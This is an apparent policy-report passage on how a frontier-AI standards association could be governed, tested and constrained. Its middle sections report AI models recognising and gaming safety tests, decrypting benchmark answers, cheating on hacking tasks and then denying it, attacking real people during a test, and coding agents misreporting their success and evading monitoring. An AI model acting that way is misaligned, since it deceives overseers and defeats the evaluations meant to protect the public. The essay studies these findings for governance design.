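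Opinion polls suggest that many people favour caution about AI in general. Austin cites surveys in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, 63 percent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. These answers give a board almost no help with a particular test, because respondents can approve of safety in the abstract without giving anything up.

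In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis accepts part of this argument, writing that questions about values and the future economy "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". But he separates those questions from the standards body's technical work, even though deciding how much risk is acceptable involves both.

Tom Wheeler objects that the labs have defined the problem too narrowly. Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama and had earlier run the trade associations of the cable and wireless industries. Writing for Brookings in July 2026, he called Hassabis's offer of a standards body "obviously self-serving" but wanted governments to build on it. He argued that standards should also cover the companies' wider behaviour and its effects on the public, from data centres to jobs. He and Blair Levin had already called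 for enforceable common standards in a 2024 Brookings article.

Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar view because they think the public will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and leaves jobs, privacy and inequality unexamined. They would reserve seats for public interest organizations and protect funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. They would also not let industry money fund the work of defining what counts as "safe".

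However, a board with a remit wide enough to cover data centres, employment and biological weapons could easily trade one issue against another, and few governors would understand all three. It would probably work better to leave jobs and data centres to legislatures and limit the association to severe accidents and misuse, as Thomas proposes. The public would still have a good claim to seats, because it would suffer most of the harm from such accidents and misuse.

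Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* argues that only government can supply this democratic element. An elected government can claim to speak for more people than any consumer group. But a supervisor usually sees a rule after the association has drafted it. A public board member could question the draft while it was still easy to change and warn the supervisor about what the association had left out.

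### Employees, users and people at risk

German workers sit on the boards of their accident insurers because they are the people who get hurt. By contrast, a model that helped someone start an epidemic would endanger an AI lab's employees no more than anyone else, and they often own shares that a delay could make less valuable. They would mainly contribute what they know. An engineer may have seen a failed test that the company did not report, or watched managers shorten a safety review.

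Thomas's safety officers could pass on some of this knowledge, but their employers would choose them. In Germany, a firm with more than 20 employees must appoint safety delegates and involve its works council, if it has one, in appointing them. An AI statute could go further by letting a lab's technical staff elect a delegate by secret ballot and protecting that delegate from dismissal. More than a thousand lab employees asked for government help with a slowdown in a July statement, which suggests that candidates would come forward. One or two such seats seem sensible, but giving employees half the board would mostly add people with a stake in the same companies.

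Users have different interests again. Businesses that buy AI models want them to be reliable, and would notice faults that laboratory tests missed. But users also want better models soon. The four consumers who sued the labs in September complained that a slowdown would give subscribers worse products. If the board had a single "public" seat, a users' representative could fill it and vote against the interests of people who bear the risk but get little of the benefit.

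The public is the hardest group to represent, because it includes nearly everyone and has no organization of its own. A national election for one seat on a technical board would attract little interest. Hospitals, public-health departments, water companies and electricity operators might represent the public better. They would have to deal with an epidemic or a cyberattack, they employ people who understand the danger, and they already have associations that could nominate a governor. They would not speak for everyone. Some also buy AI from the labs, so the rules would have to exclude anyone with a large contract.

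People in other countries would be exposed too. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments, partly because the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan would otherwise be reluctant to accept an American industry body's certificates. Secret test results would make this awkward, but the governors in those seats could vote on general standards without seeing how a particular model might be misused.

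Any of these members would need more than a vote, since the others could outvote them. They would need their own paid staff, access to the association's unpublished findings, and the right to refer a decision to the supervisor, which would have to answer publicly within a fixed time. The German unions bring much of this with them, but a single public governor facing delegates from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on the statute for it.

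## How frontier AI differs from the industries with a record

In an association of a dozen developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would make up a quarter of the membership. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so no three firms could dominate its membership that way. Brokerage and nuclear power also had better ways to measure safety than frontier AI has, and their products didn't change every few months. So lessons from those industries may not apply to AI labs.

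### Few members, linked by investment

A dozen firms are easier to watch than thousands, as Thomas argues, but each one has more power to block a decision. If a rule needs a two-thirds vote, five firms can stop it in an association of 12, while more than 1,000 would have to object in an association of 3,000. One firm can also work against the association from outside. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, mentions reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. One brokerage among thousands would be unlikely to have that kind of influence.

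Several of the likely members also own shares in other likely members. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. When Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of it and Google 13.4 percent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Microsoft also bought shares in Anthropic and has long been a major investor in OpenAI. Meta seems to be the only one of the six without such a tie.

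Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Anthropic's founders still control the company, so Google cannot tell Anthropic how to vote in an association. The commercial ties are probably more important. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If it did, Anthropic could lose funding as well as sales when a model failed a safety test.

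These ties would make it hard to find impartial judges. Suppose SAFA began with only its three planners as members and had to decide whether Anthropic had broken a rule. Anthropic could not judge its own case, and Google would have a stake worth about $147 billion in the outcome. That would leave OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, to decide alone.

Rivalry could help with enforcement, because a firm often gains when a competitor has to obey a rule. Shareholdings in competitors weaken this incentive only a little. If Google took business worth $100 million from Anthropic, its stake in Anthropic would lose about $13 million, so Google would still gain far more than it lost. But Google also earns money from Anthropic as a supplier and reseller, which gives it a reason to hold back that OpenAI doesn't have.

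Cloud companies may also know things about a lab that the other members don't. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that partnerships with AI developers gave cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that might be unavailable to others. That information could help a supervisor that suspected a lab of hiding a training run. But the cloud company it would have to ask could be a shareholder in the lab and a fellow member of the association.

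The best reply is that an investor has good reason to want the lab to be safe. Nuclear plant owners worried enough about their shared reputation to found INPO, and an accident at Anthropic would hurt Google far more than an accident at one plant hurt the typical owner of another. This reply holds for a disaster that investors think is likely, but if they think it is remote, the certain cost of a delay may matter more to them. An association could limit the problem by publishing its members' stakes in one another and having governors with no ties to any lab settle disputes.

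### Tests without a settled standard

Testers of frontier AI models have much less to rely on than people who inspect brokers or nuclear reactors. An examiner can count a broker's capital and compare it with the legal minimum, and reactor inspectors have decades of experience with valves, pumps and the people who run them. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Once most models score near the top of a test, testers can no longer use it to distinguish between them. Developers often report results without stating the uncertainty in them, and a certificate may describe a model that the company has since changed.

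Rare behaviour is difficult to find even with a good test. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A tester needs about 150 runs to have a 95 percent chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 50 runs, and about 300,000 runs if it occurs once in 100,000. Users of a popular model could run it that many times in much less than a day.

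No one has settled which test results should stop a release. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute put it through simulated hacking tests with its protective filters turned off. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. This is a trend in the wrong direction, though it doesn't show that the released product was more dangerous, because the filters exist to block such attacks. No common standard specified how large an increase was acceptable.

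### Models that recognize a test

Some models can also tell that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

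Labs publish some evidence of this in *system cards*, the testing reports that accompany new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator use tools that read the model's internal states to look for signs that it took a situation for a test. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains, fairly, that the card hardly indicates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an outside examiner cannot correct for the effect.

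A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that offered an easy way to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it, so an examiner who saw only the runs with the line would have underestimated the cheating almost fivefold. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. These figures are tentative because they come from one task and the work took only a couple of days.

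In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found an error in the opposite direction. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for moved the results, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct or false.

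The two experiments may be more consistent than they look. peralice's line told the model both that it was being tested and that the test measured behaviour. In both cases, the model's belief about what the examiner wanted seems to matter more than its awareness of being tested. This is still a problem for an association, because the same test could make one model look safer than it is and another more dangerous.

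Bad test results are easier to interpret than good ones. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AI Security Institute study cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Evidently, models that recognize tests do not always behave well in them. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test in July, the institute examined whether the model had misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real, as a lab might argue. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often decided its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies'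 models, and recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when a model seems to believe the test is a simulation.

People also behave differently under inspection. Operators at Peach Bottom slept on duty, but INPO's visitors never found them asleep. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers exposed the fraud by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to study real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. About 2 percent included a serious misrepresentation of the agent's success, and about 2 percent included serious evasion of monitoring.

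Records of real use narrow the difference between AI and older industries. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI already monitors its models during training and internal use as well as testing them. Nguyen and colleagues would have the new body certify a lab's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single set of results. This approach would suit frequent failures, such as agents lying about their work, but would be much less useful for learning whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because waiting for real use to reveal that would be too dangerous.

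### If the first large failure is irreversible

Most of the older bodies improved after something went badly wrong. INPO followed Three Mile Island, compulsory grid standards followed the 2003 blackout, and Congress created the auditing board after Enron. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has a 10 percent chance of a major failure each year, and that the first failure leads to reforms that cut the chance to 1 percent. Over 30 years, it would expect about 1.2 major failures, compared with 3 if it never reformed, but the reforms would come too late to prevent the first.

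The worst AI accidents could be irreversible, as Thomas warns, and too large for anyone to compensate. The deaths at Bhopal were irreversible too, and the chemical industry adopted its code afterwards. But Bhopal killed thousands of people in one city, while an engineered epidemic could kill people in every country before any government had agreed on a reform.

*Near misses*, incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not, might teach the same lessons with much less harm. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching an airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly avoided a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such incidents from pilots at every airline.

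AI testers have already learned something from near misses. After the July incident, the AI Security Institute suspended its riskiest hacking tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By October 1 it could resume most of its testing. The institute had also used the incident to test another model, GPT-6 Astra, by looking for the same kind of attack in simulations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had similar incidents during tests in 2026, so an association would have had plenty of incidents to learn from.

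Near misses have affected the companies' public positions too. In September OpenAI disclosed more cases of models misbehaving in testing. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Most industries did less before people died, but by early December no federal law had followed.

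Some lawyers would let courts award punitive damages for near misses. Thomas doubts this would work, because a statute or a slow series of court decisions would have to define a near miss while the technology kept changing. An association could define near misses more easily, since it could revise its definition each time members reported something new.

A near miss is informative only if it has the same cause as the accident people fear. An agent that breaks out of a hacking test probably resembles one that could cause serious damage later. Biological misuse gives fewer warnings. A developer can count the suspicious requests its filters block, but a request that gets through may look like ordinary laboratory work until people fall ill. An association that relied on near misses could therefore become good at preventing damage by agents and still know almost nothing about biological misuse.

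### Models in use before release

Even a clear finding about frontier models may not stay true for long. Early in November peralice published evidence that telling models they were being tested hardly affected their cheating. Four days later Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which did respond to being told. If an association had based a rule on the first finding, the rule would have been out of date within four days.

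FINRA has a partial answer to the problem of slow rule-making. Minor or uncontroversial rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas would treat updates to AI tests the same way. This deals with the problem fairly well, provided that members do not describe every weakening of a test as minor.

A nuclear plant needs a licence before it can operate, but an AI developer can use a new model internally as soon as it chooses. Submitting a model to outsiders before its public release doesn't help if the lab is already using it. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, lets its engineers use it at once, and plans a public release in May. If it submits the model 30 days before release, outsiders first see it in April. By then, the engineers could have used it for about three months to write company software, handle confidential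 data or help design its successor.

The most important work may also happen through internal use. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the company's stock-market filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A model built mainly for that purpose could greatly affect the next generation of models without ever going on sale. A company with such a model would also have less reason to submit to a body whose main penalty was to delay a release.

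A check at release is still useful against deliberate misuse. It comes at roughly the right time, because someone who wants a biological weapon is much more likely to be among a lab's millions of customers than among its employees. It comes too late to prevent theft of the model or accidents caused by the model's own actions inside the company.

Supporters of an association can reply that it need not wait for a model's release. Nguyen and colleagues propose that labs guarantee access to models used only internally. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company even if other labs do not. Evaluators inside a lab could watch a model from its first day of use, but they would still need the authority to restrict that use, which is much more intrusive than approving a finished product.

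### Hirst's exception for emergencies

If the danger is so great that outsiders must be able to restrict what a company does with its own model, an association may be the wrong body to do it. In his summary on openDemocracy, Hirst made an emergency exception for an ecological crisis so severe that the state had to centralize power and ration scarce resources. He also thought the state must always keep the peace and mobilize resources for public purposes.

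AI risk resembles his example in some ways. If a safe pace of development required a national limit on computing power, each lab's allowance would reduce what remained for the others. An association of labs would divide the total among its own members, and the largest would probably get favorable shares. A government would also need to enforce the limit, as far as it could, on foreign and open-weight models, whether or not their developers belonged to the association.

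Hirst's main reason for preferring many associations to one state is also weak for frontier AI. He wanted people with different ideas of a good life to organize different schools and health services. A family that chooses an unusual school mostly affects itself, but if one group of labs accepts a higher risk of an epidemic than another, everyone faces the higher risk. Variety might still help researchers discover better tests, but that doesn't entitle any group to choose a lower standard of protection for other people.

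One argument against treating AI as an emergency is that computing power would be harder for the government to ration than water. In a drought, officials can measure how much water is left and estimate how much each household needs. Nobody can yet calculate how much computing power is safe, and the tests that might help are unreliable. A central authority could easily set a limit far too strict or far too loose, and would depend on the labs for much of its information.

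Emergencies are also supposed to end. A government can stop rationing when the rain returns, but powerful AI models will presumably remain for decades. An exception with no end would put a permanent central authority over a technology that more and more people use at work and at home. Hirst would have disliked that, since one of his aims was to reduce the burden on the state. Much of the work would also be routine, and checking security, reading incident reports and repeating tests don't require emergency powers.

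Even real rationing has relied on industry associations. In 1917 and 1918 the US War Industries Board decided which uses of steel and other materials had priority, while committees from each industry supplied figures and helped carry out the decisions. Hirst's exception therefore need not apply to all of AI governance. It fits a limit on the pace of development or an order to stop using a dangerous model much better than it fits the design of a test.

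It is hard to tell when an AI emergency has begun. People can watch a reservoir fall for months, but a dangerous model might give little warning. Congress would therefore have to create any power to ration or halt development before most people agreed it was necessary. That power would be available to every later president, including one who wanted to punish a particular company. The administration has already used export controls to make Anthropic switch off Fable 5, under a law that Congress did not write for AI emergencies. A statute could at least require the government to give its reasons for an order and to end it after a fixed period unless a court or Congress extended it.
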